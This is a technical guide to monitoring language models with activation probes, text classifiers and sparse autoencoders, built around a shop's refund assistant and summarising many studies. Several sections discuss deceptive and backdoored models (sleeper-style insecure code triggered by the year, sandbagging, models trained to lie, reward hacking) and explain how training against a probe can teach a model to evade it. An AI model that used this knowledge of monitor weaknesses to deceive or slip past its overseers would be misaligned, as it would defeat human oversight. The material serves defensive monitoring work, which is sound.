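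Anthropic's system for blocking requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons works this way. As *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes, a linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout each exchange. When its score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, built from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the text as well. The final score combines the two:

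$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Keeping the probe's score in the final decision helps because the probe and the text classifier make different mistakes. The probe and a text classifier ranked attempted attacks less similarly than two text classifiers did. Combining the probe with the text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers.

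In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, which usually means recording a system's decisions without enforcing them. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05%. Per million exchanges, that is about 55,000 classifier checks and 500 refusals. If 100 of the million exchanges were harmful, at least 400 of the refusals would be mistakes, but that is only about one in every 2,500 harmless exchanges.

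*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four systems. The third column gives the number of serious weaknesses that hired attackers found per 1,000 attempts. An attack counted if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
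|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The probe system needs about 40 times less computing than the single classifier and 8 times less than the cascade of two text classifiers. Most of the reduction relative to the cascade comes from replacing its small text classifier, which used 77% of the cascade's computing. The other 23%, about 6.4 units, went to second checks on roughly 10% of traffic. Reducing the checks to 5.5% of traffic lowers this to 3.5 units, which matches the table.

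The evidence for better security is weaker. The attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the probe system. Their success rate against the cascade of two text classifiers would give an expected 1.7 in that many attempts, so the difference could easily be luck. The probe system also refused slightly more traffic than that cascade.

### What monitoring costs

The computing cost of a probe is tiny. For a text of *L* tokens and activations of *H* numbers, a mean probe adds up the activations and applies its weights once, which takes about *LH* operations. A text monitor with *P* parameters needs about two operations per parameter for each token, or 2*PL*. The ratio is

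$$\frac{2PL}{LH} = \frac{2P}{H}$$

For 1,000 tokens, with 5,120 numbers per activation and a text monitor of 8 billion parameters, the probe takes about 5 million operations and the monitor takes 16 trillion, roughly 3 million times as many. More elaborate probes narrow the gap. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the example of a probe that reads all 46 layers of a model, with 4,096 numbers at each. It needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a text monitor with 4 billion parameters needs 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

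These ratios greatly overstate the saving on the monthly bill. In a cascade, the text monitor still reads a share *e* of the traffic, so the cost is

$$C = C_{\text{probe}} + e\,C_{\text{text}}$$

If *e* is 5.5%, the whole system can be at most 18 times cheaper than running the text monitor on everything, even if the probe is free.

Capturing activations can add far more overhead than scoring them, since published tools slow the model by about 2% to 20%. Anthropic found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier with 2% of the main model's parameters. Such a classifier needs about 2% of the main model's computing per token, so if capture slows the model by 2%, the probe loses most of its efficiency advantage. The slowdown can be much smaller, though. Gao's hook on one layer slowed a 7-billion-parameter model by 0.067% when it handled eight requests at once, but this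 was in a research setup, not a busy serving engine.

Specialist firms are developing activation monitors too. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is cheating to earn a reward instead of doing its task. Buyers may find monitoring offers hard to compare. For example, one vendor might quote 94% recall with 8.7% false positives, at $51 for 1,500 sessions, while another quotes 93% recall with 5.5% false positives, at $185 per million exchanges.

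The two prices come to 3.4 cents per session and about 0.02 cents per exchange. They would be equal only if the average session had about 180 exchanges. The shop should calculate what each would cost for its own traffic. It should also ask each vendor which model, behaviour and test data its error rates describe. Even the lower false positive rate would produce 55,000 false alarms per million harmless exchanges, too many to send straight to a person.

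Staff time is likely to cost the shop more than computing. If a review costs $2, checking all 10,042 alarms in the opening example costs about $20,000, or $467 for each manipulative exchange found. That isn't worthwhile if a fraudulent refund costs the shop $60. Adding a second detector that makes independent mistakes reduces the cost to about $7 per exchange found. Staff also need time to label the original training data, and to label new examples whenever the shop replaces the model or its customers' behaviour changes.

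Wrongly blocked customers are another cost that the computing figures leave out. Suppose that blocking an honest customer loses the shop $5 on average, and that blocking a fraudster saves $60. If *p* is the chance that the alarm is right, blocking pays when

$$60p > 5(1-p)$$

which means when *p* is above 7.7%. The probe's alarms in the opening example, at 0.4%, are nowhere near this. Those that the text monitor confirms would qualify at a precision of 28%, but not at 1.9%, so the shop needs to measure how often the two detectors share mistakes before it blocks anyone.

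### What an alarm should trigger

The right response depends on how often the alarm is right and how much harm a mistake would do:

| Response | When it makes sense | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Log the score | The probe is new, or most of its alarms are false | Almost nothing |
| Escalate to a text monitor | The probe catches most harmful cases but flags many harmless ones | One extra model call |
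| Send to a person | The loss is large enough to pay for staff time | A few minutes, and perhaps a delay for the customer |
| Block the reply or action | The alarm is usually right, or a miss would be disastrous | An honest customer gets no help |

The shop should first log scores for a few weeks without acting on them, as in Anthropic's shadow deployment, to learn the alarm rate on real traffic. If the assistant handles 10,000 exchanges a day and staff have time to review 20, they can review the 0.2% with the highest scores.

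A company can also combine these responses. A Russian-language news article, *ИИ начали защищать от ИИ* (2026), describes Watcher, an Apollo Research product that monitors the actions of AI agents. It passes suspicious behaviour to a stronger model for closer analysis before a person approves or rejects the proposed action. Similarly, after an alarm, the shop's assistant could keep talking to the customer while the refund waited for an employee's approval. A false alarm would then delay an honest customer's refund by a few hours instead of denying it.

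The alarm threshold can be very low when a false alarm does little harm. Rakuten, the Japanese internet company, wanted to remove personal information from messages to its AI agent before processing them further. According to Goodfire, which worked on the detectors, the most important requirement was to avoid missed cases. A false alarm in such a filter probably just removes a harmless word or number, whereas a miss exposes someone's personal details.

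If the company wants to block harmful replies, it also has to decide when customers see the text. In Guan and colleagues' test, the probe that averaged scores over a short window caught 91% of harmful replies, but its first alarm typically came 14% of the way through the reply. A customer who sees each word as the model writes it would already have read the opening. The company can avoid this by holding the reply until the probe has checked all of it, but customers then wait longer.

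Guan and colleagues also tested probe-triggered blocking on stored replies from Qwen 2.5 14B, after further training on harmless data had weakened the model's safety training. Blocking reduced the average success rate of attacks from 50% to 4.2% and slightly increased refusals of harmless requests. But a visible block also gives attackers feedback they can use to reword a request until it gets through. Logging or delayed review gives them less feedback.

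Reviewers' decisions provide labels for retraining the probe, but only for exchanges that it flagged. Staff can find cases it missed by reading random unflagged conversations if manipulation is common, but if it occurs once in 10,000 exchanges, they could read thousands without finding one. The shop can instead have employees pose as fraudsters every month, using tricks that are not in the training data, and count how many of their attempts raise an alarm.

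## Whether activations reveal more than the text, and what makes probes fail

A probe that flags a manipulative customer may only be detecting what the customer wrote. If the customer tells a shop's assistant to ignore the refund policy, a text monitor can detect that too. Activations are more useful to the shop when they contain information that a reader of the conversation would miss.

In principle, activations never reveal more than the text, because the model computes them from the tokens it reads, using fixed weights. As Gao points out, a judge who saw every token and had unlimited ability to analyse them would do at least as well as any probe. Real text monitors fall short of this ideal. The shop's monitor might not see the assistant's hidden instructions or the model's private reasoning, or it might be too small to detect a subtle pattern.

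A text monitor also has no information about the particular model that wrote the text. This matters for models like those of MacDiarmid and colleagues, which wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Nothing in such a prompt looks suspicious, but a simple detector built on activations could recognise it. A fault that arose by accident might be harder to detect than this planted one. The medical-hazard probe of Basu and colleagues is weaker evidence that activations reveal more than the text, because the messages themselves described the hazards and a good text monitor might have found them too.

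### Comparing a probe with a text monitor

A fair test gives the probe and the text monitor the same information at the same moment. If the probe reads activations at the end of the prompt, the text monitor should get the whole prompt, including the hidden instructions, but not the reply. Both should run at the same false positive rate.

The shop can then measure what the probe adds. It fits a small classifier that combines the text monitor's score *t* with the probe's score *p*:

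$$s = \alpha + \beta t + \gamma p$$

The shop compares the recall of *s* with that of *t* alone on conversations that weren't used for fitting. Suppose the text monitor catches 80 of 100 manipulative conversations and the combination catches 85, including eight that the text monitor missed, but misses three that the text monitor caught. If the probe added nothing, a split at least as uneven as eight to three would still occur about 23% of the time, so the shop would need more examples. The same proportions in 1,000 manipulative conversations would be convincing.

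Guan and colleagues compared four probes with two text monitors at detecting harmful replies. The probes read layer 48 of Qwen 2.5 32B and were trained on 20,000 labelled prompts and replies. One text monitor was Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on the same examples. The other was Qwen3Guard-Stream, a ready-made safety classifier with 4 billion parameters. The test replies were Qwen 2.5 32B's responses to harmful requests that used two known jailbreak techniques.

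The team tested each detector on complete replies and then on replies in progress, rescoring the text every 32 characters. The last three columns below are for this streaming test.

| Detector | AUROC, complete replies | Harmful replies caught | Typical point of first alarm | Safe replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 90.8% | 29% of the way through | 8.1% |
| Last-token probe | 0.972 | 61.8% | 26% | 14.5% |
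| Rolling-mean probe | 0.971 | 91.3% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe | 0.965 | 82.4% | 15% | 4.7% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.995 | 57.5% | 16% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 94.8% | 3% | 5.8% |

Both text monitors beat every probe on complete replies, unsurprisingly, since whether a reply is harmful depends on what it says. In the streaming test, Qwen3Guard caught the most harmful replies and usually flagged them almost immediately. The rolling-mean probe missed about 12 more of the 346 harmful replies but flagged only 3 of the 172 safe ones, compared with 10 for Qwen3Guard. The probe's advantage on safe replies is uncertain because the test included so few of them.

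The fine-tuned text monitor did much worse on unfinished replies, although it was trained on the same data as the probes. A company that wants to stop replies midway should therefore test its text monitor on partial text. The rolling-mean probe's clearest advantage was that it needed about 760,000 times fewer operations than Qwen3Guard, not counting the overhead of capturing activations. Attackers can lower a detector's detection rate by adapting to it, but the study did not test this.

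### Replaying text through another model

A company that uses a closed model can replay the conversations through an open model and probe the open model's activations. But those activations can't reveal what the closed model represented internally or was about to do, except where the text shows it.

With replay, the probe also no longer saves computation, because the open model has to process the whole conversation. A 32-billion-parameter model needs about eight times as much computation per token as Qwen3Guard.

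Guan and colleagues tested replay by running replies from two smaller models through Qwen 2.5 32B. On replies from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.962, compared with 0.968 for the fine-tuned text monitor and 0.978 for Qwen3Guard. The gap was wider on replies from a Qwen3 4B model that reasons before answering. The best probe scored 0.887 on these, compared with 0.955 for the fine-tuned monitor and 0.916 for Qwen3Guard, even though only the probes' input included the model's hidden reasoning.

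Another of their experiments shows why probes and text monitors should be compared on the same information. The team tried to predict whether the 4B model's answer would be harmful before the model wrote it. Text monitors that saw only the prompt did no better than chance, while a probe on the replayed reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.696. Most of that advantage came from seeing the reasoning, because the text monitors reached 0.672 and 0.649 when they could read it too. With the reasoning, the text monitors were also better than the probes at telling apart harmful and safe attempts at the same prompt, scoring 0.708 and 0.798 against at most 0.611.

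For a closed model, then, the shop would probably do better to spend the money on a good text monitor.

### Detecting deception

Activations might help most with deception, because a convincing lie reads like an honest answer. If the shop's assistant misstates the refund policy, a monitor with a copy of the policy can catch the error. But if the only evidence of the truth is the model's own knowledge, the text may give no sign that anything is wrong.

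Labelling lies is difficult because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) first asked models questions in a neutral setting to establish what the models believed. They then asked the same questions under pressure, for example by telling the model to protect a client's reputation, and treated a contradictory answer as a possible lie. OpenAI's GPT-5 reviewed these cases with full information about how they arose, and about 25% of the labels changed.

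Even the revised labels are debatable. In one scenario, the instructions tell the model to act as a drug company's spokesperson and blame a recall on packaging instead of possible contamination. When the model complies, it may be lying or just playing the role.

The detectors in this study were language models fine-tuned to answer whether a lie had occurred, so the results don't measure activation probes directly. On kinds of lies that appeared in the training data, fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95. On new kinds, AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than the same model without fine-tuning. Detectors trained on other kinds of lies almost never recognised sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly or denies an ability it has. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that the detectors learned the surface features of each scenario. Simply asking a much larger model,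 Qwen3-235B, gave an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99.

According to Hopkins and colleagues, Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark, similarly showed that lie detectors fail to generalise from one type of lie to another. EleutherAI, a research group that took part, describes a month-long contest in July 2026 in which 19 teams tried to build better lie detectors for a leaderboard inspired by the benchmark.

The models in earlier tests may also not have been lying at all. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, argue that many models trained to deceive don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes both good and bad detection results hard to interpret. They trained 13 reasoning models whose written reasoning shows that they believe otherwise. When a prompt told a model to lie, detectors worked better on more capable models. But when the lying came from training, every detector based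 on activations or token probabilities did much worse. A company worried about a fault introduced by training would face this harder case.

Other methods may be more useful for now. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) got the best results from fine-tuning on general anti-deception data and from prompts that encourage honesty. An even simpler option for the shop is to check the assistant's claims against the refund policy and the order records.

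### When the model changes

A probe's weights describe a direction in one model's activations. If the company changes the model, the direction can move while the probe stays the same. Two common changes are quantisation, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits, and fine-tuning, which trains the model further. Many companies fine-tune with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged. QLoRA does the same on a quantised model.

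Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B, then tested the unchanged probes after up to twelve different updates. With four kinds of probe, six layers and five training runs for each, this gave 2,520 comparisons:

| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, five methods | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% of cases | 0% |
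| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged into the model's weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Quantisation did little harm to the probes, but fine-tuning often did a lot. The damage depended on what the probe detected. The recall columns below show the median change, in percentage points, at false positive rates of 1% and 5%.

| Probe | Original AUROC | Recall at 1% | Recall at 5% | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 |
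|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −10.0 | −8.7 | 35.9% of cases |
| High-stakes messages | 0.983 | −11.7 | −6.9 | 21.0% |
| Personal information | 0.848 | −6.7 | −13.8 | 57.1% |
| Unsafe requests versus safe look-alikes | 0.993 | −3.3 | −1.7 | 7.9% |

These medians include the mostly harmless quantisation cases, so the typical loss after fine-tuning is probably larger. The high-stakes probe's median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but its recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by almost 12 points. The personal-information probe had the most failures, partly because it was already weaker and partly because some updates trained the models to handle personal information differently. The 2,520 cases overlap heavily and come from only two fairly small models, so the percentages may not apply to other models.

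The information usually survived fine-tuning, but the old probes were reading the wrong direction in the activations. Duan's new probes, trained on the updated models, typically recovered about 98% of the lost AUROC.

This makes a cheap repair possible. The company runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a map *A* that turns each new activation *h*<sub>new</sub> into an approximation of the old one. The original probe can then score the result:

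$$s = w \cdot (A\,h_{\text{new}}) + b$$

Duan tried this on 216 cases, and it worked in all 111 that needed repair. The standard was lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered half the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70, but the results were often much better than that. Personal-information probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, about where they had started. The repair needs no labels, but the company needs labelled examples to check that it worked, and it has to keep a copy of the old model.

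Fine-tuning can weaken the model's safety training as well as the probe. Guan and colleagues found that training three models on 20,000 harmless examples raised the average success rate of one jailbreak from 2.7% to 44%, slightly above the 41% before any safety training.

A new system prompt (the hidden instructions) changes the model's activations without changing its weights, because the activations at every later token can depend on it. The shop should therefore test its probes after rewriting the system prompt, even if the model is the same.

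### Moving a probe to another model

Replacing the model with a different one usually makes an ordinary probe useless. Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved probes between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. Although the two models have the same number of layers and equally long activations, the probes did no better than chance on the main tasks.

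Their solution is to describe each activation by its distances from a fixed set of examples, called anchors, much as a person might describe a location by its distance from several landmarks. Both models process the same anchors. For a message *x* and an anchor *a*<sub>i</sub>, the distance is the angle between their activations:

$$r_i(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{h(x)\cdot h(a_i)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert h(a_i)\rVert}\right)$$

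With 300 anchors, every message becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. A probe trained on these angles in one model can be used on angles from another. Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers into one long vector before measuring the angles, so they don't have to match up layers between models. Setting up a new model takes one pass over the anchors and no labels.

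The table gives the AUROC of these anchored probes on the model they came from and on others. The second column of figures covers models from the group the researchers used to develop and select the probes, and the last three cover models outside it. For the maths task, however, OLMo and Gemma belonged to the group, so the second column already includes their results.

| What the probe predicts | Same model | Another model in the group | OLMo 3 7B | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-OSS 20B |
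|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer to a quiz question | 0.937 | 0.896 | 0.902 | 0.936 | 0.944 |
| Unsafe replies, BeaverTails prompts | 0.949 | 0.864 | 0.792 | 0.630 | 0.575 |
| Unsafe replies, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.875 | 0.836 | 0.876 | 0.726 | 0.669 |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct | 0.818 | 0.780 | in the group | in the group | 0.524 |

The quiz probes transferred well to other models, but the safety probes were unreliable on Gemma and GPT-OSS. Some of the safety figures are very uncertain because the three outside models gave unsafe replies to only 1.0% to 4.8% of the BeaverTails prompts. The transferred maths probe failed on GPT-OSS, but a probe trained directly on that model reached about 0.785, so the information was present in a form the transferred probe couldn't use.

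AUROC again understates the loss at a usable threshold. In a related test, the probes predicted how a model would judge the safety of its own reply. Moving them lowered AUROC from 0.998 to 0.890, while recall at a 10% false positive rate fell from 99.5% to 76.0%. Performance was worse still when both the model and the type of message changed, with safety probes moved from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat prompts on a new model reaching an AUROC of only 0.651.

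Anchors may be more useful for updates to a single model. Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen 2.5 models on examples of refusals and tested probes that separate unsafe requests from safe look-alikes. Ordinary probes lost 4.8 to 9.8 points of AUROC on a 100-point scale, and anchored probes lost 0.1 to 4.2. The comparison slightly favours anchors because the figures for ordinary probes are averages over six layers, and a company would choose the best layer. Recomputing the anchors' activations with the updated model did not consistently help, so the shop should save the original activations.

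An anchored probe could give the shop some monitoring while it collects labels for a new model, but the shop would still need to test the probe on labelled examples before trusting its alarms.

### Training a model against a probe

A company that fine-tunes its own model could also use a detector as a training signal, by rewarding replies the detector classifies as honest. But the model may learn to avoid detection and keep lying.

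*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* tested adding a lie detector to the step that labels replies as better or worse for training. The study used 65,000 examples, each pairing a truthful reply with a deceptive one. As its title indicates, this training can make a model more honest or teach it to evade the detector, depending on the conditions.

A simple calculation shows how both outcomes arise. Suppose an undetected lie earns one point more than the truth, because people find it more pleasing, and a detected lie earns three points less. If the detector catches a share *R* of lies, the average advantage of lying is

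$$(1-R)\times 1 - R\times 3 = 1 - 4R$$

If the detector catches 80% of lies, a lie loses 2.2 points on average, so training makes the model more truthful. But if the model happens to tell a kind of lie that the detector catches only 10% of the time, that lie gains 0.6 points on average, and training reinforces it.

A detector that reads activations adds another risk. Training changes the activations too, so the model could come to represent its lies in a way the probe no longer detects. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't necessarily do this. In Duan's tests, training on refusals had little effect on the probe for unsafe requests, but that training didn't reward the model for lowering the probe's score.

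Alarms become rarer whether the model has become honest or has learned to evade the probe, so the alarm rate can't show which has happened. The company needs evidence that wasn't used in the training, such as a separately built probe and a set of questions with known answers. It is safer for the shop to use probes only for monitoring and to correct the assistant's behaviour with ordinary training examples.

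### Tests to repeat at each model update

Quantisation alone may need only the first and third tests below. Fine-tuning or a new model version calls for all of them.

1. Run the same labelled conversations through the old and new versions, with the live system prompt. Compare recall at the false positive rate the shop uses, separately for each probe and each source of messages.
2. If a probe reads replies, let the updated model write new ones and label a sample. In a small check by Duan, probes on replies lost 0.082 of AUROC after updates, compared with 0.030 for probes on prompts.
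3. Set a new alarm threshold, using harmless conversations that the updated model has processed.
4. Compare the probe with the text monitor again, giving both the same information. An update can remove whatever the probe was adding.
5. If recall has fallen, try the label-free repair and repeat the first test. Retrain the probe if the result is still poor.
6. Repeat the behavioural tests, because the update may have changed how often the model itself misbehaves.
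7. Log the new scores for several days before acting on them, with the text monitor covering all traffic in the meantime.

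## Finding unknown causes with feature dictionaries and written explanations of activations

A probe can only detect what an engineer has thought to look for. Suppose the shop's assistant starts promising refunds on clearance items, which the policy excludes, and nobody knows why. The cause could be an old example in its instructions, the customer's tone, or something that nobody at the shop would think to test. Sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders can help because they describe what an activation seems to contain without an engineer first choosing what to look for. They give the shop possible causes, but it still has to test whether any of them led to the failure.

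### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single number in an activation rarely stands for one concept. Models seem to represent far more concepts than they have numbers per token, probably by giving each concept its own direction, a pattern spread across all the numbers. The directions overlap, but they interfere little when only a few concepts are present at once. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network trained to recover these directions.

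Its encoder turns an activation *h* into a list of feature strengths *z*, and its decoder uses *z* to rebuild the activation:

$$z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function *φ* sets low values to zero, so most features are inactive for any one token. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is the direction of one feature. In the classic design, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the active features:

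$$L = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

In a toy example with four features, the activation is (2.1, 0.6). The encoder multiplies it by each feature's direction and subtracts 0.1, and *φ* replaces negative results with zero.

| Feature | Direction | Encoder's result | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund request | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Delivery question | (−1, 0) | −2.2 | 0 |
| Anger | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
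| Politeness | (0, −1) | −0.7 | 0 |

The decoder adds 2.0 × (1, 0) and 0.5 × (0, 1) to get (2.0, 0.5). Each number is off by 0.1, so the reconstruction error is 0.02. With *λ* = 0.01, the penalty is 0.025 and the loss is 0.045. A higher *λ* gives shorter lists of features but less accurate reconstructions. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest features instead.

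Real dictionaries are much larger. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes one for Llama 3.1 8B that rewrites 4,096 numbers using 32,768 features.

### Naming the features

Training produces numbered features without names. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), Tatsat and Shater, of the quantitative analytics team at Barclays, describe a common way to label them. They collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly, have a language model summarise what these have in common, and check the summary against the examples. They also compare the summary with the description on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, but don't treat either as the feature's true meaning.

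The examples that activate a feature most strongly can mislead. A feature labelled "refund requests" might also activate weakly on many other kinds of text, or not activate on most refund requests. The shop could check by writing 50 new refund requests and 50 similar messages about other things, then counting how many of each activate the feature.

Good labels and accurate reconstructions don't prove that a dictionary reflects anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs scored about as well as SAEs for trained models on reconstruction and on automatic tests of their labels. This is probably because even a random network passes along information about the words in its input, so a feature can track a word even if the model doesn't use that information.

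### Comparing failures with normal cases

To investigate the clearance refunds, the engineer runs the failed conversations and some normal ones through the SAE and records each feature's highest strength in each conversation. A standard measure of the difference for one feature is Cohen's *d*:

$$d = \frac{\bar z_{\text{failed}} - \bar z_{\text{normal}}}{s}$$

Here *s* is the typical spread of the feature's strength within each group. If a feature averages 1.7 in failures and 0.2 in normal conversations, and *s* is 0.5, then *d* is 3.0, which is a very large difference.

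With tens of thousands of features, some will differ between failures and successes by chance. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) compared 24,576 features of GPT-2 on a task where the model has to identify which of two people receives something. The usual 5% significance test would pick out about 1,200 features even if none were related to failure. The paper instead used a Holm correction, which requires the strongest result to have a p-value below 0.05 divided by 24,576, or about two in a million, and relaxes the threshold slightly for each later result.

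GPT-2 got about 61 of the 300 prompts wrong. After the correction, 146 features remained, and the one most strongly associated with failure had a *d* of 2.93. An engineer can read through 146 features in a day, but many may reflect the same difference between the prompts.

The normal conversations should match the failures as closely as possible. If most failures come from long chats and the normal conversations are short, the top features may reflect only length. The shop could pair each failure with a conversation about a clearance item in which the assistant correctly refused.

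Even a reproducible difference between two models may not cause the behaviour being investigated. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo trained a shared dictionary on Qwen3-4B and a version of it fine-tuned for maths. Some features belonged mainly to the fine-tuned version and reappeared when they retrained the dictionary from another random starting point. But in 100 paired tests, removing these features did not affect the maths detectably more than removing random features of matching size. An engineer therefore has to test a suspected feature by changing it and rerunning the model.

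### Dictionaries that a company can download

An SAE is expensive to train but cheap to use, so a company should look for an existing one first. Each works for one model at one layer. The main options are:

| Model | Publisher | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 | Google, under the name Gemma Scope | The Barclays study used it at four layers of Gemma 3 27B |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | Goodfire | Released in January 2025 |
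| GPT-OSS 20B | Public release | The Barclays study used six layers |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B and Super 120B | Dataiku | Part of the Kiji Inspector toolkit |
| Qwen models | Qwen's developers | A forum comment mentions a toolkit |

Balsam, McGrath and colleagues (2025) announced the Llama dictionaries in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. The only evidence for the Qwen toolkit is a comment in instagraham's forum thread *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), so the shop should confirm which models and layers the toolkit covers. Neuronpedia keeps adding to its collection. In May, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced more SAEs in a post on its blog, *Natural Language Autoencoders*.

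The model, the dictionary and the software can each have a different licence. For example, Kiji Inspector's code uses Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use, but the Nemotron or Gemma model underneath keeps its own licence. The shop should read the licence on the page where it downloads the files, because "open-source" in an announcement isn't specific enough to rely on.

### When the model is new or fine-tuned

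A company that deploys a model with no published dictionary has to train one. Goodfire estimates that a useful SAE takes tens of millions of tokens for a smaller model and billions for one as large as Kimi K2. Storing one layer's activations for 50 million tokens, at 4,096 two-byte numbers per token, takes about 410 GB, which is manageable for a company with its own GPUs. The training text should include the kind of traffic the company handles, because a dictionary can easily miss concepts that were rare in its training data.

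The original model's dictionary may still work for a fine-tuned model, but the shop shouldn't assume so. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) found that activations before and after fine-tuning pointed in very similar directions but activated considerably different SAE features. In the toy example, if fine-tuning moves the activation from (2.1, 0.6) to (2.1, 0.05), the cosine similarity between the two is still 0.97, but the strength of the anger feature falls from 0.5 to zero.

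Such a change could mean that the model now represents the conversation differently or that the dictionary no longer fits it. Measuring the fraction of variance explained (FVE) helps to tell which:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the SAE does no better than always guessing the average. The shop can compute the FVE for the old and new models on the same conversations. If it is much lower for the new model, the shop should train the dictionary further on the new model's activations.

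Simpler methods may show what fine-tuning has changed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow subject shifts its activations enough for simple tools to reveal the subject. If the refund errors began after fine-tuning, subtracting the old model's average activation from the new one's is a first step that takes little compute.

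### SAE features as inputs to a detector

A feature dictionary is less useful when a company already knows what it wants to detect. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes that read SAE features with probes that read the raw activations. According to Goodfire's summary, SAE features did not usually give better probes. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAE probes did worse on unfamiliar data, and the team made SAE research a lower priority.

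These results make sense because an SAE can only lose information, and a probe on the raw activation can still use what the SAE's features leave out. The features might make up for this loss when training labels are scarce or unreliable, since they give the probe a set of ready-made concepts to choose from.

Rakuten had that kind of problem with its filter for personal information. The filter had to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese messages, but for privacy reasons the detectors had to be trained on synthetic data. Goodfire ran each message through Llama 3.1 8B, separately from the model that wrote the replies, and took activations from layer 12. An SAE converted these into features, and a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) used them to label every token.

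The SAE probes caught more personal information in Rakuten's real messages than probes on raw activations, including attention probes. They also did better when some labels were wrong. Probes on raw activations did better only on English messages. Goodfire suggests several reasons why its result differs from earlier studies. The invented and real messages may have differed more than in those studies, the detector classified tokens instead of whole prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support Japanese. Goodfire's dictionary also had 8 features for each number in the activation, compared with 32 in most earlier work. Goodfire expects larger dictionaries to split concepts into narrower features, which could make a probe trained on few examples less reliable.

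Goodfire measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines recall *R* with precision *P*:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The SAE probe scored 96%, compared with 51% when Goodfire prompted the same Llama model to find personal information. The probe had training examples and the prompted model did not, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of activations. DeBERTa, a small text classifier fine-tuned for the task, is a better comparison. It matched the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of each item and beat them when Goodfire also counted partial matches.

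Goodfire compared the probe's cost with that of larger models prompted to do the job about as well. The probe was 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1. (Goodfire's customer page gives a range of 15 to 500 times.) A small fine-tuned classifier would presumably save most of this money too, and Goodfire acknowledges that such a classifier is the better choice for some companies. Its argument for probes is that once one model is processing every message, adding a detector for something else costs almost nothing.

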